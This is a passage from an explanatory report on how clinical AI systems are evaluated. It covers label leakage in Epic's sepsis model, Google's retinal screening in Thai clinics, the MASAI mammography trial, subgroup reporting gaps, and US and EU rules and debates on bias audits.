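The two AUCs differ largely because Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently. Epic used cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and set the onset when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria from Medicare and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and counted only scores from before the patient met those criteria. Singh objected that Epic's definition teaches a model to recognise sepsis when clinicians do, although "we know that clinicians miss sepsis."

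According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would suit doctors and nurses better. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but raise the share of missed cases above 67%, and it would leave the AUC unchanged.

### When the model follows the doctor's suspicion

A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture, a lactate measurement and perhaps antibiotics. If a sepsis model uses these orders as inputs, its score rises soon after the doctor places them. When the patient later meets the criteria for sepsis, the model appears to have predicted it, although the doctor suspected it first. Researchers call this label leakage, because the inputs already contain information about the answer.

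Like the chest-drain shortcut, label leakage can go unnoticed in tests at other hospitals, because doctors everywhere order blood cultures when they suspect sepsis.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, using 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the sepsis criteria. The researchers calculated each patient's highest score up to each of three moments.

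| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any of the four orders as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the bottom row, a flagged patient was no more likely to have sepsis than any other patient. The AUC also depended on the type of order. It was 0.53 using only scores from before the blood culture and 0.61 using only those from before fluids. Doctors often order a culture when they already have a strong suspicion.

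Part of the fall occurs simply because the record contains less information early in a stay. Patients with sepsis typically had 22 orders on record when the first sign of treatment appeared and 79 when they met the criteria. Using each patient's highest score also puts patients with sepsis at a disadvantage, because they had far fewer chances to get a high one. Half of them met the criteria within five hours, whereas half of the other patients stayed for more than 86 hours.

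To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Between the second and third tests, its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell by 0.15. The extra 0.06 is a rough estimate of how much the Epic model gained from clinicians' actions. A more direct test would delete the orders from the records and recalculate the Epic scores. Jenna Wiens, who led the study, said only that the team suspects some inputs encode, "perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis."

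Doctors' suspicions are still good evidence of illness, so it is right to use them in a model that plans tomorrow's intensive-care beds. They are a shortcut only in a model meant to warn the doctor.

*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* (Becker's Hospital Review) quotes Epic's response that other organisations had studied the same model in clinical settings and published findings of positive effects on patients. This can be true even if the Michigan result is right, because an alert that gives the doctor no new information may still bring a nurse or pharmacist to the bedside sooner. The evidence on treatment times is mixed. Kamran and colleagues cite a study in which patients with sepsis did not get antibiotics earlier when the hospital used the model.

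Even a score calculated before a patient meets the sepsis criteria may come too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports that 153 clinicians who read descriptions based on eight real cases recommended starting antibiotics, on average, 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, a standard definition of sepsis. A model that gives four hours' notice of Sepsis-3 would alert these clinicians three hours after they would have begun treatment.

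### The second version in four health systems

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Hospitals can adjust this version using their own past data. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations still had the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed the new version through 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. Staff received alerts from the new version, while the original ran without alerting them.

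| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC before the sepsis criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC before clinicians' first relevant order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Score threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

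The original version's AUCs in the same encounters were between 0.65 and 0.84, and the new version did better at every site. Its AUC barely fell when the researchers used only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, which is good evidence that it does not depend mainly on those orders.

But the AUCs aren't comparable with Kamran's, because this study included people who visited only the emergency department. At MetroHealth, half of all encounters lasted about five hours or less. Many of these patients were presumably not very ill, and a model can easily rank them below patients with sepsis. This may also explain part of the difference between MetroHealth and Michigan, where stays were longer.

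Missing inputs also had a large effect. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. In Michigan, this removed 30% of the sepsis cases, so a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches only about 42% of all cases.

The thresholds in the table show why one hospital can't copy another's settings. A threshold of 14 caught 60% of the remaining cases in Michigan, while Emory caught the same share with a threshold of 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60%.

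The alert burden looks heavier when researchers judge every score separately. If a patient has a high score on Monday and develops sepsis the following Sunday, an analysis of whole stays counts the score as a success, although it would have been little use to staff on Monday. To catch one case that began within the next 12 hours, hospitals would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.86 for whole stays and 0.62 for single predictions, with about 24 false alerts for each true one. Wong and colleagues simulated silencing repeated alerts for eight hours, which reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

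Wong and colleagues also compared AUCs by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Differences between groups mostly followed how common sepsis was in each group. Some groups were small, with 30 sepsis cases among Asian patients at MetroHealth and 45 among Hispanic patients at Michigan. Groups with equal AUCs can also have different numbers of missed cases at a shared threshold.

The definition of sepsis limits this audit more seriously. Under Sepsis-3, as the study applied it, a patient has a suspected infection only if staff order a culture and give antibiotics. If doctors miss sepsis more often in one group, the missed patients are counted as not having it. A model that misses the same patients then appears correct, much as a model that predicted costs appeared accurate while underestimating Black patients' needs.

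### Alerts that change the outcome

An alert can influence the diagnosis later used to judge whether it was correct. For example, a doctor may respond to an alert by ordering a culture and giving precautionary antibiotics to a patient whose kidneys are failing for a reason other than infection. The patient now has organ damage and a suspected infection, which together meet the Sepsis-3 definition, so the alert counts as correct. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a study of the original version in two county emergency departments, lists this among its limitations because the alerts were active throughout. The model still performed badly, and random alerts would have matched its specificity.

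Successful treatment can make a model's alerts appear less accurate, and the effect grows as the treatment prevents more cases. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis without early treatment. If the alerts lead to treatment that prevents sepsis in 30 of those 40, the records will show only 10 cases, and the share of correct alerts will appear to fall from 40% to 10%.

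Staff saw only the new version's alerts while the original ran silently, so any extra diagnoses prompted by those alerts would have made the new version look better by comparison. A large effect is less likely because the hospitals had already been using alerts from the original, and Wong and colleagues found that the rate of sepsis stayed the same after the new version went live. However, a stable rate could also result from two effects that cancel out. The researchers would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care.

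A silent trial avoids both effects, but true diagnoses can still be missing. Suppose a silent model marks a mammogram as suspicious and the radiologists do not. Nobody takes a biopsy, so the result counts as a false alarm until a cancer appears, perhaps a year later. *AI Mammogram Diagnosis Under Real-World Conditions* describes a test of Google's breast-cancer system in which the researchers checked diagnoses after three months. The system had higher sensitivity than the first human reader and statistically equivalent specificity. Three months is probably long enough to biopsy the women whom the radiologists recalled, but too short for most cancers that the radiologists missed to appear.

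### Google's eye-screening system in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that Thailand had about 4.5 million patients to screen and 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures away, and a result could take up to 10 weeks. Google's system was more than 90% accurate in earlier tests and could, in principle, give a result in under 10 minutes.

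Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics over eight months. The system rejected images below a set quality, and because nurses often worked quickly in poorly lit rooms, it rejected more than a fifth of them. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. Nurses were frustrated when an image in which they saw no sign of disease was rejected, and some spent time retaking or editing images.

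Slow internet connections caused further delays. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* puts the upload time at 60 to 90 seconds per image, so uploading one photograph of each eye would take two to three minutes. One nurse said the clinic had screened only 10 patients in its first two hours, although people had been waiting since 6 a.m.

An accuracy figure based only on accepted images would not reflect any of this. If a system detects 90% of the disease in the images it accepts but rejects the images of a fifth of patients, and none of those patients reaches a specialist, it detects only 0.8 × 90% = 72% of the disease overall, assuming the disease is equally common among accepted and rejected patients. The additional missed cases would also come mainly from clinics with poor lighting, and few datasets record lighting conditions.

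During the study, the researchers changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images alongside patients' medical records (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). The clinic therefore did not refer all of these patients automatically, which spared some an unnecessary journey. The system also helped nurses to identify disease at once and refer patients sooner. Beede described one nurse, who had screened 1,000 patients on her own, as "unstoppable" with the tool.

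The system itself did well in a larger prospective study in Thailand, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, which covered 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020. Specialists checked every image as a precaution. The system's accuracy for sight-threatening disease was 94.7%. It found 91.4% of cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists, with nearly equal specificity. These results and those of the earlier study can both be right, because a system can read usable photographs very well in a clinic that struggles to produce them.

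### What the MASAI mammography trial settles

The MASAI trial randomly assigned women in Sweden's breast screening programme to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) summarises the trial's three analyses, the largest of which included 105,934 women.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
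| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those that appear between screening rounds, so they include cancers that screening missed. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. This met the trial's standard for being no worse, but did not show that AI reduced interval cancers. Reading workload fell by 44%.

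These results are much stronger evidence of benefit than an AUC because the women were ordinary participants in screening, the radiologists could respond to the system's output as they chose, and the follow-up could reveal cancers that both the radiologists and the system had missed.

The higher sensitivity needs cautious interpretation. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of those cancers and the interval cancers. If AI had found the extra 1.4 cancers per 1,000 women without affecting interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.76) = 78%. Most of the gain therefore comes from the additional cancers found at screening, some of which might never have harmed the women. The trial did not measure such overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

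It also does not show which features the system uses. Suppose the system gave higher scores to images from one type of scanner, as one of Tsue and colleagues' mammography models did. The trial's results would include any errors this caused, and the benefit for women in the trial would still be real. But the system might do worse in another country with different scanners, or in a small group of women within Sweden. The rates in the table correspond to only about 175 interval cancers in the whole trial, too few to compare small groups reliably.

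Trials of AI-assisted colonoscopy have also had favourable results. In a trial with 685 patients, doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 54.8% of patients when they used AI and 40.4% when they did not. In another, with 1,058 patients, the figures were 29.1% and 20.3%. Neither trial measured whether fewer people later developed cancer.

An accurate model does not always make doctors more accurate. In a randomised trial with written cases, doctors scored 76% with access to GPT-4, by now an old model, and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Doctors can also accept a model's mistakes. Sánchez cites a mammography experiment in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestions were wrong. A radiologist may therefore fail to correct a mistake that comes from a shortcut, even where the hospital requires a human to make the final decision.

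### Monitoring after deployment

In April 2020, nurses at the University of Michigan reported that they were receiving too many sepsis alerts, and the hospital paused the alerts three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021) considers two explanations. The sepsis model may have become less accurate because the new patients differed from those in its training data (dataset shift). Alternatively, many alerts may have been correct, since more than a quarter of hospitalised patients in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died.

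The hospital can't distinguish between these explanations by counting alerts alone. It also needs to know which flagged patients were ill, but those diagnoses arrive later and may depend on the alerts. Pausing the alerts can be reasonable in either case, because even accurate alerts are disruptive when there are too few staff to respond.

Small groups are especially hard to monitor. Michigan's 45 sepsis cases among Hispanic patients occurred over four months, about 11 a month. If the model flagged 7 of 11, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would run from about 35% to 85%, so a serious decline could go unnoticed for many months. Pooling data from several hospitals would provide more cases but could hide a failure at one of them.

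Updating a model with recent data can also introduce errors. All four health systems adjusted the new Epic version using their past records, and all had used the original's alerts before the switch. If those records include decisions that the old alerts prompted, the new version may have learned to repeat some of the original's mistakes.

Little evidence yet shows whether methods for reducing bias keep working in clinical use. *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* (Tseng, Holbrook and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 studies of such methods published between 2018 and 2024. It rated 11 as preliminary technical evidence and five as clinical validation. None met its standard for clinical implementation, which requires a prospective evaluation or use in patient care.

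Hospitals may also need to monitor how well their staff perform without AI. In a colonoscopy study that Sánchez cites, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced. After they began using it routinely, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it. The study compared two periods without random assignment, so other changes may have contributed to the decline. But if AI use caused some of it, comparing doctors with and without AI after its introduction would overstate the benefit, because their unaided performance would have worsened.

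## Surveys of how often such tests are done, and the rules that ask for them

In *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues reviewed 173 papers from 2010 to 2024, analysed 37 of them in detail, and concluded that most machine-learning studies in medical imaging neither test for shortcuts nor report on them. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from the people around him.) Developers could run many shortcut tests on data they already have.

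That conclusion is plausible, but 37 out of 173 is not the share of imaging studies that run a test, because the 37 papers describe ways of detecting or reducing shortcuts. To estimate that share, reviewers would have to draw a random sample of all imaging studies and check each one for a test.

*Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset* examines a public collection of single slices from brain scans. The study suggests that radiologists left a cue when they chose the slices, because models could classify the tumours accurately from images with no information about the tumour itself. No other paper that used the dataset mentioned this flaw.

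External validation is easier to count, because papers normally say where their test patients came from. *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (Ktena, Wiles and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier estimate that 24% of published studies test on outside patients or compare results with clinicians' performance. That figure combines two practices, so the share with external validation alone may be lower. Even among the 16 bias-reduction studies that Tseng and colleagues reviewed, only four clearly tested the method on independent outside data. The review's search ended in October 2024 and excluded studies that used MIMIC mainly as a technical benchmark.

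Many papers don't describe their patients well enough for a reader to check for bias between patient groups. Of 118 studies of AI in oncology, 58% reported the patients' sex, 51% their age and 5% their race, according to *Transparency and Representation in Clinical Research Utilizing Artificial Intelligence in Oncology*.

### Commercial products and FDA-authorised devices

Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, found 545 published validation studies of 252 commercial radiology products. Only 77 of the studies gave both the number of patients and the product's results for groups defined by sex, age or race.

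| Attribute | Studies giving patient numbers by group | Studies also giving results by group |
|---|---|---|
| Sex (excluding single-sex studies) | 366 of 453 | 59 |
| Age | 79 of 545 | 40 |
| Race or ethnicity | 45 of 545 | 8 |

Newer studies were not significantly more likely to give results by group, and neither were studies that the manufacturer had sponsored.

One author searched PubMed and a register of products with the European CE mark in November 2024. The review excluded company white papers and could not include unpublished tests. It also counted only analyses by demographic group, although Walston and colleagues note that many validation studies compare results across scanner manufacturers or clinical settings. Those comparisons are more direct evidence about shortcuts, so 77 of 545 understates how often researchers look beyond the overall score.

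An overall score says little about a group whose results are missing. If a group makes up a share *x* of the sick patients and the overall sensitivity is *S*, the lowest sensitivity the group could have is

*S*<sub>min</sub> = 1 − (1 − *S*) / *x*,

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. This limit applies if the product misses nobody outside the group. Studies of one chest X-ray product had an average sensitivity of 84%, and 47% of their patients were women, so the sensitivity for women could be as low as 66%. For a group making up 14% of patients, it could be zero. Walston and colleagues used each group's share of all patients, which may differ from its share of the sick ones. The results are arithmetical limits, not estimates of how the product performs.

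Later reviewers can't always fill the gap by combining studies. The same team calculated that 14 of 21 tuberculosis datasets had too few patients to estimate sensitivity well for each sex. Estimating a sensitivity near 90% to within 5 points requires about 139 patients with tuberculosis of each sex.

Most AI devices in the United States reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one, usually without a prospective trial. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices and three of the trials. Nine of the 34 trials reported a subgroup analysis,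 and three had a primary outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death or serious illness. The paper's summary describes all 34 trials as prospective, but its table lists four as retrospective.

The researchers took trial numbers from the FDA's public summaries, so they would miss any trial that a summary didn't list, even a well-known one, and any test that a company never published. Their count is therefore better evidence of what a hospital can look up than of what testing manufacturers have done.

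The public summaries rarely describe the test patients, though estimates of how rarely vary. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found no demographic characteristics for 95.5% of devices and no bias assessment for 91.3%. *Artificial intelligence in cardiology* cites a study of 692 devices authorised from 1995 to 2023, in which 77.9% of summaries had no demographic data and only 3.6% gave race or ethnicity. The difference between 95.5% and 77.9% may come from which devices each team chose or what it counted as demographic data. For the 168 devices authorised in 2024, *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found race or ethnicity in 15.5% of summaries, so reporting of race seems to have improved from a very low level. The summaries may omit evidence that the FDA saw.

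### Why reviewers can't average the gaps

Alluhaibi searched six databases in August 2026 and kept 87 of 1,842 records on bias in diagnostic models. The review excluded 92 reports at the final stage because they gave no results by group, so the 87 it kept come mostly from researchers already interested in disparities. The table shows how much even these researchers left out.

| Information reported | Share of the 87 records |
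|---|---|
| Number of patients in each group | 83% |
| Split of the data by patient, not by image | 47% |
| Uncertainty of the group results | 44% |
| Decision threshold and how the researchers chose it | 36% |
| Source of the demographic data | 30% |
| Results for combinations of attributes | 22% |
| Fairness monitoring over time or after deployment | 8% |

Some records were reviews or methods papers, which had less reason to report every item. One person also did the first round of screening.

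Alluhaibi decided against combining five studies that looked similar. One measured how often a model wrongly assigned the label "no finding", two compared rates of missed disease, one reported gaps in true positive rates, and one measured accuracy on a benchmark with deliberately introduced bias. The studies also covered different groups and diseases and used different thresholds.

Some of these differences are only in name. For the same two groups at the same threshold, a gap in true positive rates is the same size as the gap in false negative rates, because one rate is one minus the other. Different thresholds are a harder problem. In the earlier example, a model ranks two groups equally well, but every score in one group is 0.5 lower. The gap in missed cases is about 17 percentage points at a threshold of 0.75 and about 9 points at a threshold of 0, while the gap in AUC is zero. If three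 studies each reported one of these figures, their average would not describe the model.

Relative improvements are also hard to combine, because they don't show the size of the original gap. In one study in the review, a racial gap in missed cases fell by 74.7%, from about 8.4 points to 2.1.

### Binding rules and guidance in the United States

Some US device rules require manufacturers to measure more than overall performance. The rule for software that helps doctors diagnose suspected cancers requires test data with "sufficient numbers of cases from important cohorts", such as groups defined by confounders, other diseases and how the images were made (eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations). FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) has nearly the same wording for triage software. A similar rule for software that uses machine learning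 to measure structures in images also requires a description of the training data and a test set independent of it (eCFR). The eCFR text was current to 13 August 2026.

If a manufacturer followed such a rule at the two skin clinics and reported results by camera, the results would show that the camera-only model does no better than chance within each clinic (AUC 0.50). But the rules don't require masking, scrambling or any other test of which cues the model uses. "Independent" test data can also come from the hospital that supplied the training data, so the word alone doesn't require external validation. Each rule covers one type of device.

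FDA guidance is not binding. When the FDA writes in guidance that a company "should" do something, it is making a recommendation, unless the text cites a regulation or statute. In its guidance on software that marks suspicious areas in images, the FDA prints the binding requirements in italics.

The FDA's main guidance on AI devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, still appeared to be a draft in early December 2026. The draft, published in January 2025, covers what companies should submit and how they should manage a device from design to use. The FDA put the final version on its second-priority list for fiscal 2026. According to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026), the final version is now a top priority for fiscal 2027.

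FDA's final guidance on device updates, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers plans in which a manufacturer describes future changes to a model, and how it will test them, before making them. Testing these changes matters because a retrained model may learn a new shortcut. Only 16.7% of the devices authorised in 2024 reported such a plan.

There are fewer rules on measuring performance in use. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure this, but the request imposed no requirements. In an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, the FDA also asked about testing before sale and monitoring afterwards (FDA, 2026). The law firm Katten points out that this paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The paper lists worse performance in real use than in tests as one of the risks, according to Applied Clinical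 Trials (2026).

A separate 2024 rule under US anti-discrimination law, 45 CFR 92.210, forbids hospitals and other health programmes that receive federal money from discriminating through tools that support decisions about patient care. Since May 2025 they have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. Alluhaibi's October 2026 review still lists the rule among those that may apply to diagnostic AI.

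A hospital that looks only for such inputs can miss bias in tools that don't list them. The algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied did not use race, and an X-ray model can infer race from the image. The general ban on discrimination still applies in both cases.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their datasets for biases likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause unlawful discrimination. Developers must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce these biases. The data must be sufficiently representative for the system's purpose and reflect the setting in which people will use it. An AI medical device generally counts as high-risk if an outside body must assess it before sale, as is required for most diagnostic software.

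The EU AI Act was already law in December 2026, but the duty in its Article 10 did not yet apply to medical devices. The original text set a start date of 2 August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving it to August 2028. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would remove medical devices from the products to which Article 10 applies directly.

Article 10 does not prescribe a method. A developer could examine a dataset by counting patients in each group, calculating utility and detectability, or training a model on masked images. Counting patients would show that a group is scarce, but not that one clinic's photographs contain rulers. Even before the duty applies, EU device law requires evidence that a product works for its intended use. Walston and colleagues stress that neither a CE mark nor FDA authorisation shows that a product is free of bias against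 particular groups.

### STANDING Together and the reporting checklists

STANDING Together is a set of 29 voluntary recommendations on health datasets, which Alderman, Palmer and colleagues published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed. Under the recommendations, dataset creators should describe who is in the data, who is missing, how they recorded attributes such as ethnicity, and any known limitations. Dataset users should identify groups at risk of harm, compare the AI system's performance across them, and report what the data can't show.

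This documentation would help with a statistical audit, which can test only recorded attributes. But the recommendations focus on groups of patients, so the creators of a skin-lesion dataset could follow them and still not record which photographs contain a ruler.

Reporting checklists have a narrower purpose, which is to make authors describe what they did.

| Checklist | What it covers | Closest request to a shortcut test |
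|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Prediction models | Performance in important subgroups |
| CLAIM | AI for medical imaging | Tests on outside data and of robustness |
| DECIDE-AI | Early use in clinics | Errors and risks to patients |
| SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI | Plans and reports of clinical trials | Analysis of the system's errors |
| FUTURE-AI | Development through to monitoring | Sources of bias and tests under realistic variation |

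FUTURE-AI is broader than a reporting checklist because it recommends how to build and test a system. None of the six appears to have a separate item on whether a model relies on a shortcut. Authors could complete every TRIPOD+AI item without checking whether their model can identify which scanner produced an image.

### Arguments over mandatory audits

The main argument for a legal duty is that voluntary reporting has changed little. Walston and colleagues found no clear increase in the reporting of results by group, despite repeated appeals. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that companies have little reason to do more, because investors reward FDA clearance and insurers often pay for a cleared device whether or not it improves patients' health. A company that finds a shortcut may also delay its product, while competitors that never looked for one can go ahead.

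In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that a poorly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. It supports stricter treatment of devices that act more independently or whose errors would do more harm. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that the tested version of the software can become obsolete before a trial ends.

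The cost objection is stronger for some tests than for others, because a trial that follows patients for years costs far more than calculating utility or running a scrambling experiment. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose studies of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance and trials of at least 2,000 afterwards, with planned subgroup analyses. If 5% of 2,000 patients have the disease, a group making up a tenth of the trial would include only about 10 patients with it, too few for a subgroup analysis to be precise enough to be of much use.

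Privacy is a stronger objection to audits by race or ethnicity, because patients may not want to disclose this information. Walston and colleagues suggest that researchers whose local records lack it run a second test on a benchmark dataset that includes it. This can reveal a disparity in the model, but not one caused by the local hospital's scanners or routines. Article 10 allows developers to use sensitive personal data to detect bias, under strict conditions and only when other data would not be enough. Much of the information needed to find shortcuts, such as the camera or the presence of a chest drain, is less sensitive than a patient's race.

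People also disagree about who should do the testing. Provider groups have asked the FDA to hold manufacturers responsible for generative AI devices because manufacturers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Manufacturers have the training data and the model's internal representations, which outsiders usually lack. But they also have an interest in the result, and the Michigan team's evaluation of the original Epic sepsis model gave a much lower AUC than the company had reported. Walston and colleagues suggest a network of outside laboratories, which would need access to the products and enough suitable patient data.

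A rule for manufacturers may not suit models that hospitals build for themselves. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use. He argues against both treating these models as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated.

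Audits can also become a formality. Lui and Wang (2026), in *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*, suggest that the FDA's public summaries may contain plenty of technical detail but little that helps a reader assess fairness. They offer this as a hypothesis for others to test.

Under Alluhaibi's proposed audit measure, a pass can depend on the tolerance that the hospital chooses for the gap between groups. The measure divides the gap by the tolerance, subtracts 1 and counts any negative result as zero. A gap of 8.4 points gives a score of 0.68 with a tolerance of 5 points, but a perfect score of zero with a tolerance of 10. Alluhaibi therefore requires hospitals to justify the tolerance clinically and set it before they see the results. A regulator could make audits easier to compare by setting the tolerances and listing the cues to test. But developers might then test only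 the listed cues and miss ones that nobody thought to list, such as refried beans.
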